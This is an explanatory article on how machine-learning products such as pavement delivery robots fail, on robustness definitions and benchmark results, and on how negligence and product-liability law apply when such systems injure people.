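# Robustness and auditability of machine-learning systems, and legal liability when products fail

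## How machine-learning products fail and how liability works

Machine learning is a way of making software in which engineers fit a mathematical model to examples of a task instead of writing out the rules. Such models now steer delivery robots, drones and other machines that move among the public, and some of these machines have hurt people. When an injured person seeks compensation, two properties of the system matter. Robustness is how well the system keeps its performance when its inputs, data or surroundings differ from those it was built for, though mathematicians, standards bodies and legislators each define it more exactly. It is relevant to whether the product was defective or its maker careless. Auditability is the extent to which an independent party can examine the system's development, testing and operation from the available evidence. It affects whether anyone can prove that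 defect or carelessness.

### Training, testing and the data distribution

A pedestrian detector starts out as a general-purpose formula with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Engineers collect street images, have people mark where the pedestrians are, and run a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the formula's output agrees with the marks as closely as possible. This is training. If $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ the marks on it, $f$ the model and $\ell$ a penalty for each mismatch, then training looks for parameters that make the average penalty over the $n$ training images small:

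$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

A low average error on the training images is weak evidence of quality. A flexible model can fit even the accidental quirks of those images and still do badly on new ones, which engineers call overfitting. So they keep some images out of training as test data and measure the finished model on those.

The test result predicts how the robot will perform on the street only if the street resembles the test. A distribution describes which inputs occur and how often. Let $P$ be the distribution behind the training and test images, and $Q$ the distribution of what the robot's camera meets in use. Test accuracy estimates performance on $P$, but a passer-by's safety depends on performance on $Q$. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre warn that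 performance often suffers when the two differ even slightly. They cite vision systems that fail on familiar objects under new lighting, from a new angle or against a new background.

A model can fail even when $P$ and $Q$ are the same, because any set of examples is a limited sample. The number of examples needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of input variables, and a camera image has very many. Where examples are sparse, the model's output can be almost anything, and a change too small for a person to notice can flip it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues stress that this also applies to a "frozen" model, one that stopped learning before it went on sale.

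Average accuracy can hide failures in rare conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test set shows 10,000 pedestrians, and only ten of them are standing in snow. A model that misses all ten loses a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, so nobody reading only the overall figure would suspect that the robot cannot detect people in snow.

### The model and the product around it

The model is only one part of what a customer buys. It takes in an image and outputs something like "person, here, confidence 0.55". Other software compares that confidence with a threshold, plans a route and controls the brakes. The product also includes cameras and perhaps distance sensors, a remote supervisor, instructions and ongoing updates. "System" means all these parts together.

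An invented accident from Fernández Llorca and colleagues shows why the difference matters. An autonomous cleaning robot runs into a colourful baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner of similar colours, slightly injuring the baby. One possible cause is that the vision model failed to distinguish the stroller from the banner. Another is an update in which the supplier raised the confidence threshold, because earlier versions of the robot had stopped for too many things that were not obstacles and left patches of street dirty. In that case, the model detected the stroller, but the software discarded the detection because its confidence was below the new threshold. If the threshold had gone from 0.5 to 0.6, the hypothetical 0.55 above would have stopped the old robot but not the new one, with the same model output.

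A product can also stay safe when its model fails. A distance sensor would have registered the stroller as a solid object whatever its colours, and the route planner could then have steered around it despite the vision model's mistake. Since a product can become dangerous even while its model works exactly as before, test results for the model alone are weaker evidence of the product's safety than they seem.

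The same accident could have causes further from the model. Someone might have jammed the sensors or broken into the robot's control units. The operator might have failed to install a safety update. The remote supervisor might have been inattentive, or might have had a screen that didn't show the problem clearly enough to notice. A different person might be liable in each case.

### Negligence, product liability and contract

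Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to identify the standard of care the defendant should have met and show that the defendant fell below it, for example by training the model on carelessly selected images, skipping a test or failing to act on a known flaw. Liability depends on the defendant's conduct, so a claimant injured by a dangerous robot may recover nothing in negligence if the firm that made it was careful.

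In a product liability claim under EU law, the claimant must show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires, but need not show that anyone was careless. A new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. US law divides defects into those of manufacture, design and warnings, and in principle the maker's care is irrelevant there too. In practice, Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that a court judging a design may compare it with the alternatives that existed, which comes close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care. A trained model's dangerous behaviour usually comes from its design and data rather than from a manufacturing error, so for these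 products the difference between product liability and negligence is smaller in practice than in principle.

The claims available also vary by US state. According to an overview by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Florida allows claims in strict liability, negligence and breach of warranty, while Indiana does not allow claims for breach of an implied warranty (a promise about quality that the law reads into a sale). When software counts as a product is still disputed in the US. If a court treats it as a service, the claimant will usually have to prove negligence.

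Contract law covers broken promises. A delivery company that buys robots with a written guarantee of safe operation in winter can sue the seller if they fail in winter. A passer-by has bought nothing and normally has no such promise to rely on. Contracts still affect passers-by indirectly, because the firms behind the robot use them to settle which firm bears the loss. Software vendors have long protected themselves with disclaimers and caps on liability. According to IAPP, US courts are gradually weakening that protection. It cites the litigation over a data breach at the hotel group Marriott, in which a judge found that the IT contractor Accenture owed a duty of care directly to Marriott's customers.

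Some legal systems add strict liability for dangerous activities. The victim then has to prove only that a danger the defendant is responsible for has materialised, not that there was a defect or fault. Fernández Llorca and colleagues doubt that this resolves the hard questions, because an operator who has paid the victim will very likely try to recover the money from the maker or a component supplier, and will then have to prove fault or defect.

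The possible defendants are the maker of the finished robot, the supplier of a component such as the camera model, and the deployer (the business or public body that uses the robot in its work). A saboteur, if found, is also liable. In US product liability, an injured person can claim against any link in the supply chain, according to Gabison and Xian. Some claimants look beyond the firm whose name is on the machine. A New Jersey cyclist who says a robot struck him plans to sue both Uber and an autonomous-vehicle company (Cortright, 2026, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*).

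A defendant may argue that someone else is responsible. A vendor is less likely to be liable for the software's design or for missing warnings if the customer has substantially modified the software. A vendor who built exactly what the customer specified may also have a defence if the specification was the problem.

### What the claimant has to prove

The injured person ordinarily has the burden of proving that they suffered damage, that there was a defect or fault, and that the defect or fault caused the damage. In a US civil case, this usually means showing that each element is more likely than not to be true, so the claimant loses if the evidence on any one of them is evenly balanced.

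Even damage can be contested. A 73-year-old parking attendant is suing Starship Technologies, a maker of pavement delivery robots, over an incident in a university car park in Arizona in 2023. According to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), she alleges that a robot crossed in front of her, then reversed and knocked her down, and that the company failed to operate it safely. The police officer who came to the scene recorded a cut on her arm. In the lawsuit, she cites a spinal fracture that doctors diagnosed later, so she may well have to show that the fall caused it. Starship gave the police video from the robot, and no court has yet ruled on her allegations.

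Defect and causation are harder to prove, as the stroller accident shows. Suppose the family hires an expert, and the defendant cooperates and hands over the technical documentation (the maker's written account of the system's purpose, design, data, tests and limits) and the logs (the automatic record of what the robot received, did and produced). The expert finds no stroller on the list of detected objects. The raw sensor data look normal, so jamming is unlikely. The robot kept moving forward until it hit something. That may be enough for *prima facie* evidence, a case that stands unless the other side answers it.

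The maker might argue that the stroller rolled into the robot's path because its brake was off. Or the maker might show that the same robot stops as it should in an almost identical scene with slightly different light. Fernández Llorca and colleagues list this kind of demonstration as evidence for the defendant. It could equally help the family, since a robot that detects a baby in one light and misses it in another arguably should not be on the street. Which side it helps depends on how much variation the product was required to handle.

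Even with full access, the expert may be unable to say why the model's output was wrong. The expert can inspect every parameter, but the parameters don't provide a series of steps that a person could follow from the image to the model's failure to detect the stroller. Some machines use a single model to turn camera images directly into motor commands, so there may be no list of detected objects to check. The task is often harder still because only the manufacturer has the logs, and paying someone to interpret them is expensive.

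### The delivery robot

A hypothetical case combines these difficulties. A firm sells robots that businesses use to deliver food and parcels along pavements. Each robot has a camera and a model that detects pedestrians in the camera's images. The firm may have trained the model itself or bought it from a supplier. The case has four versions, and in each one a robot fails to stop and injures a passer-by.

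**(a) The printed pattern.** A prankster has put up a printed pattern that keeps the model from detecting the person, although any human could see the person. An input altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong is called an adversarial example. In a similar version of the stroller accident, vandals put stickers on the banner so that the robot no longer detects objects around it.

(b) The firm trained the model on images of dry streets, but the robot now operates in snow. The distribution in use, $Q$, has moved away from the training distribution, $P$, which is called **distribution shift**. Nobody has attacked the system, and its test results may have been excellent.

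**(c) The retrained model.** The firm retrains the model on a new sample of data from the same kind of streets. This change in the sample is called dataset variation. Average accuracy stays the same, but the new model misses this person, whom the old one would have detected. If each model misses 200 of 10,000 test pedestrians and 150 of those misses are shared, the new model misses 50 people the old one detected and detects 50 the old one missed, which leaves the average unchanged.

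**(d) The mirror.** The passer-by is carrying a large mirror, so the camera picks up a pair of legs with a reflected piece of street above them. Nothing in the training data looked like this, which makes the case an outlier, a data point far from the rest.

In every version, the passer-by suffers the same injury and has no contract with the firm, so the claim is in negligence or product liability. The versions differ in what the maker could have foreseen, tested for or prevented, and in what traces the failure leaves.

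Something similar happened in Tallinn on 26 October 2026. A delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a city bus braked hard and collided with it, and up to nine passengers were hurt. Kaper (2026), in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, describes the robot as belonging to the delivery company Bolt and developed by Starship, while The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* names Starship as the operator. An injured passenger would first have to work out which companies to sue.

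Starship said its delivery robot misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle lights lined up. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the company's head of operations as saying that "exceptional situations do occur". But the crash happened at about six in the evening at a city junction, where bright advertisements are not unusual. A robot that crosses roads will encounter them, so calling the situation exceptional does not explain why the robot could not handle it.

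A camera on the bus recorded the collision, but the footage cannot show what happened inside the robot's software. The city's transport company alleges that the robot left after the collision, before the police arrived. Starship, citing the robot's telemetry, maintains that it stood for several minutes at a safe spot beside the road. According to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), a board member of the transport company expected the police to investigate why the robot drove off. To check Starship's account, the police would need the telemetry, which Starship held.

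## The mathematical definitions of robustness

A mathematical definition can make a robustness requirement exact enough for an expert to check, which the word "robust" alone does not. Someone still has to decide how much variation a robot must handle, because mathematics cannot determine that amount.

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, break a claim of robustness into four parts. The target is whatever should stay stable, and the modifier is whatever changes. The domain is the range of changes that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. Write $T$ for the target, $M$ for the modifier, $D$ for the domain, $\alpha$ for the tolerance and $d$ for a measure of how far apart two values of the target are. Then $T$ is robust to $M$ when

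$$d\big(T,\;T_{do(M)=m}\big)\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } m \text{ in } D,$$

where $do(M)=m$ means that someone sets the modifier to the value $m$.

Suppose the delivery robot's detector correctly reports whether a person is present in 98% of images from dry streets and 89% of images from snowy ones. The target is accuracy, the modifier is the weather, and accuracy falls by nine percentage points. The robot is robust if the tolerance is ten points but not if it is five, unless the maker excludes snow from the domain. The same robot can therefore count as robust or not, so no test could contradict a brochure that calls it "robust to weather" without stating the tolerance and domain.

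Robustness is usually described as small changes in input causing only small changes in output. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, also object that this description doesn't specify which inputs, which outputs or how small, so someone has to choose. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers mostly from the aircraft, rail and car industries, add that this is true even when a computer generates the test changes at random, because a person picked the range it draws from.

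A detector that outputs "no person" for every image is perfectly robust at a tolerance of zero, because no change in weather, lighting or pixels can alter its output. But a robot that relied on it to avoid people would run into them. Robustness is useful only together with adequate performance, which only some of the definitions below require.

### Adversarial changes

In version (a) of the robot accident, a printed pattern keeps the detector from finding a person. To define robustness against such tricks, treat an image $x$ as a long list of pixel values, and let $\|x-x'\|$ be the distance between two images. A model $f$ is locally robust at $x$, for a distance $\varepsilon$, if

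$$\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every image } x'.$$

In words, nobody can change the answer by altering the image by $\varepsilon$ or less.

The distance can be measured in several ways. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any one pixel value, the $L_0$ distance is the number of values that change, and the $L_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Faint speckle across the whole image is small in $L_\infty$ but large in $L_0$, while a printed pattern is the reverse because it changes a small patch by a lot. A detector that is locally robust to speckle may therefore have no protection against a printed pattern, even though its maker could truthfully describe it as adversarially robust.

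Local robustness also leaves out the truth. If the detector misses the pedestrian in $x$ and goes on missing her in every nearby image, it is locally robust at $x$. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three rival definitions in the literature, which differ in what they compare the new answer $f(x')$ with. Write $c(x)$ for the true answer. An attack succeeds

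- under the first definition if $f(x')\ne f(x)$, so that the answer has changed;
- under the second if $f(x')\ne c(x)$, so that the answer is wrong for the original image;
- under the third if $f(x')\ne c(x')$, so that the answer is wrong for the altered image.

All three definitions agree if the model was right about the original image and the alteration doesn't change the correct label, as when someone hangs a pattern next to a pedestrian whom the robot would otherwise have detected. They disagree if the robot would have missed her anyway, which is an error under the second and third definitions but not an attack under the first. They also disagree if the alteration removes her from the picture. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the third definition because it is the only one that guarantees an actual mistake. The second is easier to use because, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against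 Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out, a tester needs the correct label only for the original image, not for every altered one.

To get from single images to a figure for the whole model, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define what is now usually called robust risk:

$$\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

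Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $S$ for the set of alterations the attacker may make. The attacker picks the alteration with the worst result for each image, and $\rho$ is the average of those results. If the penalty $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, robust risk is the share of images on which at least one allowed alteration produces an error. Suppose the detector misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians in unaltered images and a pattern from $S$ could hide another 300. Its ordinary risk on these images is 2% and its robust risk is 32%. The constant "no person" detector has a robust risk of 100% on the same images, even though no alteration changes its answer.

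A robust risk near zero rules out the attacks in $S$ but guarantees nothing about attacks outside it. To cover version (a), $S$ would have to contain printed patterns up to some size, at every position where a prankster could hang one.

A classifier with high ordinary accuracy can still have high robust risk. For inputs of $n$ random bits, Diochnos and colleagues proved that if a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, an attacker who may flip about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits can raise its error to 50%. With 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips. This number does not apply to photographs, because they are not random bits.

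### Why no useful detector is robust everywhere

No useful detector can be locally robust at every image the robot could encounter, although a buyer would want this. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose an image of a pedestrian is gradually changed into an image of an empty street, in steps shorter than $\varepsilon$. If the detector is locally robust at every image and outputs "person" for the first, it must also output "person" for the second, then for the third, and so on until it outputs "person" for the empty street. Only a constant detector, which gives the same answer for every image, is locally robust everywhere.

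The argument depends on an unbroken chain of realistic images. If images with and without people formed two clusters separated by a gap wider than $\varepsilon$, the chain would break, and a useful detector could be robust in both clusters. Images of pedestrians have no such gap, because a person can be half hidden behind a tree, three quarters hidden, or hidden except for an elbow.

One way out is to allow a third answer. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, write it $\bot$, for "cannot certify", and call a model globally robust if

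$$\|x_1-x_2\|\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1)=f(x_2)\ \text{ or }\ f(x_1)=\bot\ \text{ or }\ f(x_2)=\bot$$

for every pair of images. Between the "person" region and the "no person" region there is then a strip at least $\varepsilon$ wide in which the model abstains and the robot can, for example, stop.

Their networks achieve this by limiting how fast each answer's score can change as the image changes. Suppose "person" scores 4, "no person" scores 1, and neither score can move by more than 2 per unit of distance. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, each score can move by at most 1. In the worst case "person" drops to 3 and "no person" rises to 2, so the answer "person" is safe. If "person" had started at 2.5, it could have dropped to 1.5 while "no person" rose to 2, so the model would abstain. A model that always abstains also meets the definition, although a robot that relied on it could not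 do its job.

Hornischer examines two other repairs. The first lets the safe distance differ from image to image, as long as it is never zero. This is too weak, because a typical stop-sign classifier satisfies it regardless of training, and a safe distance smaller than the computer's rounding error gives no practical protection. The second requires only that *most* nearby images get the same answer, which Hornischer considers a promising start.

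*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition of global robustness. Delseny and colleagues use the phrase differently, to mean the effect of several deviations at once, including deviations in the model's design. A maker can usually prove only local robustness. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that proofs of local robustness at selected points do not establish global robustness, so a certificate for 10,000 test images does not cover the image the robot's camera took just before the accident.

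### The certified radius

For a single image, it is possible to prove a safe distance for any model whatever, provided that the robot uses the model in an unusual way. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analyse the following procedure. Make many copies of the camera image, add random noise to every pixel value in each copy, run the model $f$ on all of them, and output the most common answer. If the noise $\eta$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, this vote is a new classifier:

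$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

An attacker who shifts the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote cannot swing far. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the winning answer's share of the vote and $p_B$ an upper bound on the share of any other answer. The result of the vote then stays the same for every alteration whose $L_2$ length is less than

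$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Let $\sigma$ be 0.5, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, and let "person" win at least 90% of the copies and "no person" at most 10%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)\approx-1.28$,

$$R\approx\frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28+1.28)\approx0.64.$$

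The proof constructs the model that is easiest to fool among those that give "person" a 90% share. For this model, an alteration of length $r$ lowers the share to $\Phi(1.28-r/\sigma)$, which is about 75% at a length of 0.3 and 50%, a tie, at 0.64. Because such a model could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 163 levels to one pixel value, 16 levels to each of 100 values, or 5 levels to each of 1,000. It covers less than half a level per value if every value in a 224 by 224 colour image changes equally. A printed pattern that fills 40 by 40 pixels of a greyscale image and changes each by 100 levels has a length of about 15.7, more than twenty times the radius. The certificate is a real guarantee within that radius, but it is therefore irrelevant to version (a).

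Such a certificate has other limits that matter if a maker produces it in court. It applies only to the vote $g$, so if a firm certifies the vote but sells robots that run $f$ once per image to save computing time, the certificate does not cover those robots. A certified answer can also be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same. Finally, the certificate relies on estimated vote shares, because nobody can compute those of a neural network exactly. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

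### Distribution shift

In version (b) nobody attacks the robot. It snows. Researchers treat this as non-adversarial robustness, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the Act as drawing a similar line between accidental and deliberate causes. Snow changes so much of the image that distances between pixels are little help. The simplest measure compares accuracy under the original distribution $P$ with accuracy under the new distribution $Q$:

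$$\mathrm{acc}_P(f)-\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)=98\%-89\%=9\text{ points}.$$

Nine points sounds modest. Counted in errors, the detector goes from 2 wrong answers per hundred to 11.

The gap can also mislead when someone compares two models. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust, since it loses less, but the second is more accurate in both conditions. To separate the two qualities they ask how a model compares with ordinary models of the same original accuracy. If $\beta(a)$ is the accuracy under shift that ordinary models with original accuracy $a$ reach, then

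$$\text{effective robustness}=\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)\big).$$

Suppose that ordinary detectors with 98% accuracy on dry streets have 85% accuracy in snow. If the robot's detector also has 98% accuracy on dry streets but 89% in snow, its effective robustness is four percentage points.

Now suppose the firm modifies the detector to make it more robust, and it scores 92% on dry streets and 87% in snow. Ordinary detectors that score 92% on dry streets score 76% in snow. The gap has shrunk from nine points to five, and effective robustness has risen from four points to eleven, but the detector is wrong in snow more often than before. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the modified model's accuracy under shift minus the original model's, which here is minus two points. They found positive effective robustness and negative relative robustness in models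 trained against adversarial examples, which they tested on video frames. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that measuring robustness to shift through accuracy lacks a theoretical justification, although accuracy in snow is what matters to an injured pedestrian.

If the maker can list the conditions in advance, it can measure each separately and report the worst. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) defines worst-case group accuracy as the lowest accuracy a model achieves on any group. With $P_g$ for the distribution of group $g$,

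$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\;\mathrm{acc}_{P_g}(f).$$

If snow makes up 5% of the robot's images, its average accuracy is 97.55% and its worst-group accuracy is 89%. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the corresponding measure for penalties, the largest expected penalty in any group, and shows why it is useful. Performance on any mixture of groups is a weighted average of performance on each, so it cannot be worse than performance on the worst group. The robot's average accuracy therefore stays at or above 89% however common snow is, but this guarantee does not cover fog if fog was not one of the groups.

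In an experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, a standard network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds classified 97.3% of test photographs correctly overall, but only 60.0% in its worst group. Each group was one kind of bird against one kind of background. The network had classified nearly all of the training photographs correctly in every group, so the gap did not show up in the training results.

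Some shifts, such as snowfall, happen whether or not there are robots on the street, but others happen because of the robots. Pedestrians may notice that the robots brake for people and start stepping out closer to them. The camera then captures bodies that are close and partly out of frame, which were rare in the training images. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of bank customers who adjust their finances to suit a credit model until the model no longer works.

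Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe such shifts with a distribution that depends on the model. Let $\mathcal D(\theta)$ be the distribution that results from putting the model with parameters $\theta$ into use, and let $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D)$ be that model's average penalty on a distribution $\mathcal D$. If the current robots run an older model $\varphi$, the new model's risk once it is on the street splits into two parts:

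$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta))=\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\varphi))+\Big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\varphi))\Big].$$

The first part is the error rate on images from today's streets, say 2%. The second is the error added by people's reaction to the new model, say another 1.5 percentage points. Before release, the firm can measure only the first part, because the distribution $\mathcal D(\theta)$ does not exist yet.

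The usual remedy is to retrain on fresh data, which changes the model and may change people's behaviour again. If people react weakly enough to changes in the model and the penalty function is suitably bowl-shaped, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, meaning one that is the best for the behaviour it provokes. The penalty functions of neural networks generally do not have this shape. A stable model may also not be the safest, because a different model might have led people to behave more safely.

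### Retrained models that disagree

In version (c) the streets stay the same and the model changes. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $S_1$ and $S_2$ two samples of images from the same distribution $P$, and $f=A(S_1)$ and $g=A(S_2)$ the resulting models. A firm can check whether accuracy is stable, meaning that $f$ and $g$ make about the same number of errors. A stricter property is that they give the same answers, and the measure for that is their disagreement:

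$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[f(x)\ne g(x)\big].$$

For the two models in the earlier example, which each missed 2% of the test pedestrians and shared misses on 1.5%, the disagreement is $2\%+2\%-2\times1.5\%=1\%$. Two detectors that each miss 2% could disagree on anywhere from 0% of pedestrians, if they miss the same people, to 4%, if they have no misses in common. Freiesleben and Grote mention that many different parameter values can give similar performance, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Delseny and colleagues add that a finished model's behaviour can also change if its parameters change slightly when engineers transfer it to the machine that will run it.

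One comparison shows only how two particular models differ. To learn how much the results depend on the training sample, the firm can draw many new samples at random from its own data, train a model on each, and record for every test pedestrian $x$ the share $p(x)$ of models that miss her. The average of $p(x)$ is the average miss rate, and the spread around it shows how unevenly the risk falls across pedestrians. If $p(x)$ is 2% for everyone, each newly trained model is equally likely to miss any pedestrian. If $p(x)$ is 100% for one pedestrian in fifty and zero for the rest, the average miss rate is still 2%, but every model misses the same people, which is arguably worse even though the training procedure is perfectly stable.

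Stability also has a worst-case version. A training procedure is stable to within $\beta$ if replacing any one training example changes the penalty on any input by at most $\beta$. Averages are stable in this sense if the data are bounded. For example, replacing one of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 with another number in that range changes their mean by at most a thousandth. If the numbers are unbounded, replacing one can change the mean by any amount.

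### Bad training points and unfamiliar inputs

Outliers raise one problem during training and another in use. For the training problem, statisticians use the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of the data that someone has to replace to move the result arbitrarily far.

Suppose the robot's engineers measure its braking distance five times and get 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 metres. The mean and the median, the middle value, are both 1.2. Then someone enters the last measurement in centimetres, as 140. The mean jumps to 28.9 metres and the median stays at 1.2. A single bad value can move the mean arbitrarily far if the error is large enough, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/n$ for $n$ measurements. The median breaks down only when a majority of the values are bad, so its breakdown point is three fifths here and approaches one half as $n$ grows. Fewer bad values can still shift the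 median slightly. If the two smallest values had turned into 140, the median would have been 1.4, which is still one of the correct measurements.

Training minimises an average penalty, so extreme data points can distort the result, as they can distort any average. When engineers fit a straight line with a squared penalty, a single point placed far enough away can shift the line by any amount. Pixel values and labels have fixed limits, so for a pedestrian detector the practical measure is instead the smallest share of bad training images that pushes the error rate above a stated level. Planting bad images on purpose is called data poisoning, which Freiesleben and Grote count as a matter of adversarial robustness.

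Version (d) is the other problem. The training images may be flawless, but none of them shows a person carrying a large mirror. A plain detector has to output "person" or "no person" anyway. What the robot needs is a way to recognise that the image is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and then to slow down or call its supervisor. Formally, it needs a strangeness score $s(x)$ and a threshold $t$, and it raises an alarm when $s(x)>t$. Its quality depends on two error rates,

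$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[s(x)>t\big]\quad\text{and}\quad\Pr_{x\sim U}\big[s(x)\le t\big].$$

The first is the rate of false alarms on ordinary images, and the second is the rate of missed alarms on unfamiliar ones. A low threshold makes the robot stop unnecessarily, the same problem that led the supplier in the stroller accident to adjust its software. The second rate is hard to measure because $U$ is the distribution of everything unfamiliar, which no one can list completely.

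Delseny and colleagues describe a method that measures how far an input lies from the nearest class of training examples, in units of that class's spread. If some feature of pedestrians averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an input with the value 16 is three standard deviations away. Other methods estimate how probable the input is under the training distribution, but Delseny and colleagues warn that some of these assign a high probability to inputs from outside it. This could well happen with the mirror image, which shows ordinary legs and pavement in an arrangement missing from the training data.

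### Why one kind does not imply another

A very simple detector is enough to separate the kinds. In this example, a robot has a heat sensor instead of a camera. Its engineers take winter readings, find a median of 33 degrees for people and 5 degrees for empty street, and set the threshold halfway between, at 19. The robot classifies anything warmer than that as a person.

This detector resists bad training points because it relies on medians, which a few bad points barely change. It is also stable, since retraining it on another winter's readings barely moves the threshold. At a typical winter reading it is locally robust, because the temperature would have to change by 14 degrees to change its answer. But it is not robust to summer conditions. In July, when the paving reaches 40 degrees, it reports a person on every metre of empty street. It also reports a running engine at 90 degrees as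 a person, and gives no warning that the reading is unlike anything in its training data.

Conversely, a camera detector trained on images from every season could score 98% in both dry and snowy streets, yet fail on most of those images after an alteration too faint for a person to notice. Each retrained copy could score the same 98% but miss different people. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs would help with the mirror but not with mislabelled training images.

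Real models show some of this independence too. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, simulated weather and adversarial examples, often carried over little or not at all to shifts in real photographs. A maker who has tested the robot with computer-generated snow therefore still has to find out how it performs in real snow.

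## What robustness tests can and cannot show

Suppose the robot's maker answers a claim for compensation with test results. Each result measures one system under conditions that someone chose. Published results from 2025 and 2026 show that changing those conditions can move the same model's score, sometimes from near zero to near 100%.

### Image models under attack

The usual measure for images is accuracy under attack, which estimates one minus the robust risk defined earlier. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every model with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 of the leaderboard's models that had undergone adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. The most robust model on each test scored as follows.

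| Test photographs | Largest alteration allowed | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ length of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 8 of 255 levels per pixel value | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds) | 4 of 255 levels per pixel value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

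On ImageNet, the best model is wrong about 38 times in 100 when an attacker can shift each pixel value by up to four levels, a change few people would notice. Its 62% accuracy is still a real achievement, because models without adversarial training usually score close to zero under such attacks. But 62% is an upper bound on its accuracy under these attacks, since AutoAttack finds only some of the alterations that cause errors and a better attack could find more.

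Certificates err in the other direction, by understating robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test on 100 images that a classifier had already labelled correctly. A verification program proved the classifier robust on 76 of them when the images were slightly slanted, and on 4 when the slant was doubled. The classifier may well be robust to the larger slant on some of the other 96, because the program had a 20-minute limit and the lack of a proof does not show that the classifier would make an error.

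A high score under attack is also weak evidence that a model recognises what a person would recognise. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two adversarially trained models gave different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two models' answers. The four models used to generate the images score 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack. On images where it disagreed with another model, each model matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

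The figures near 50% are less bad than they sound, because when two models give opposite answers to every image, exactly one of them matches any given person, and their average agreement with people has to be about 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A detector that scores very well under attack could therefore still miss a pedestrian whom a bystander would have seen.

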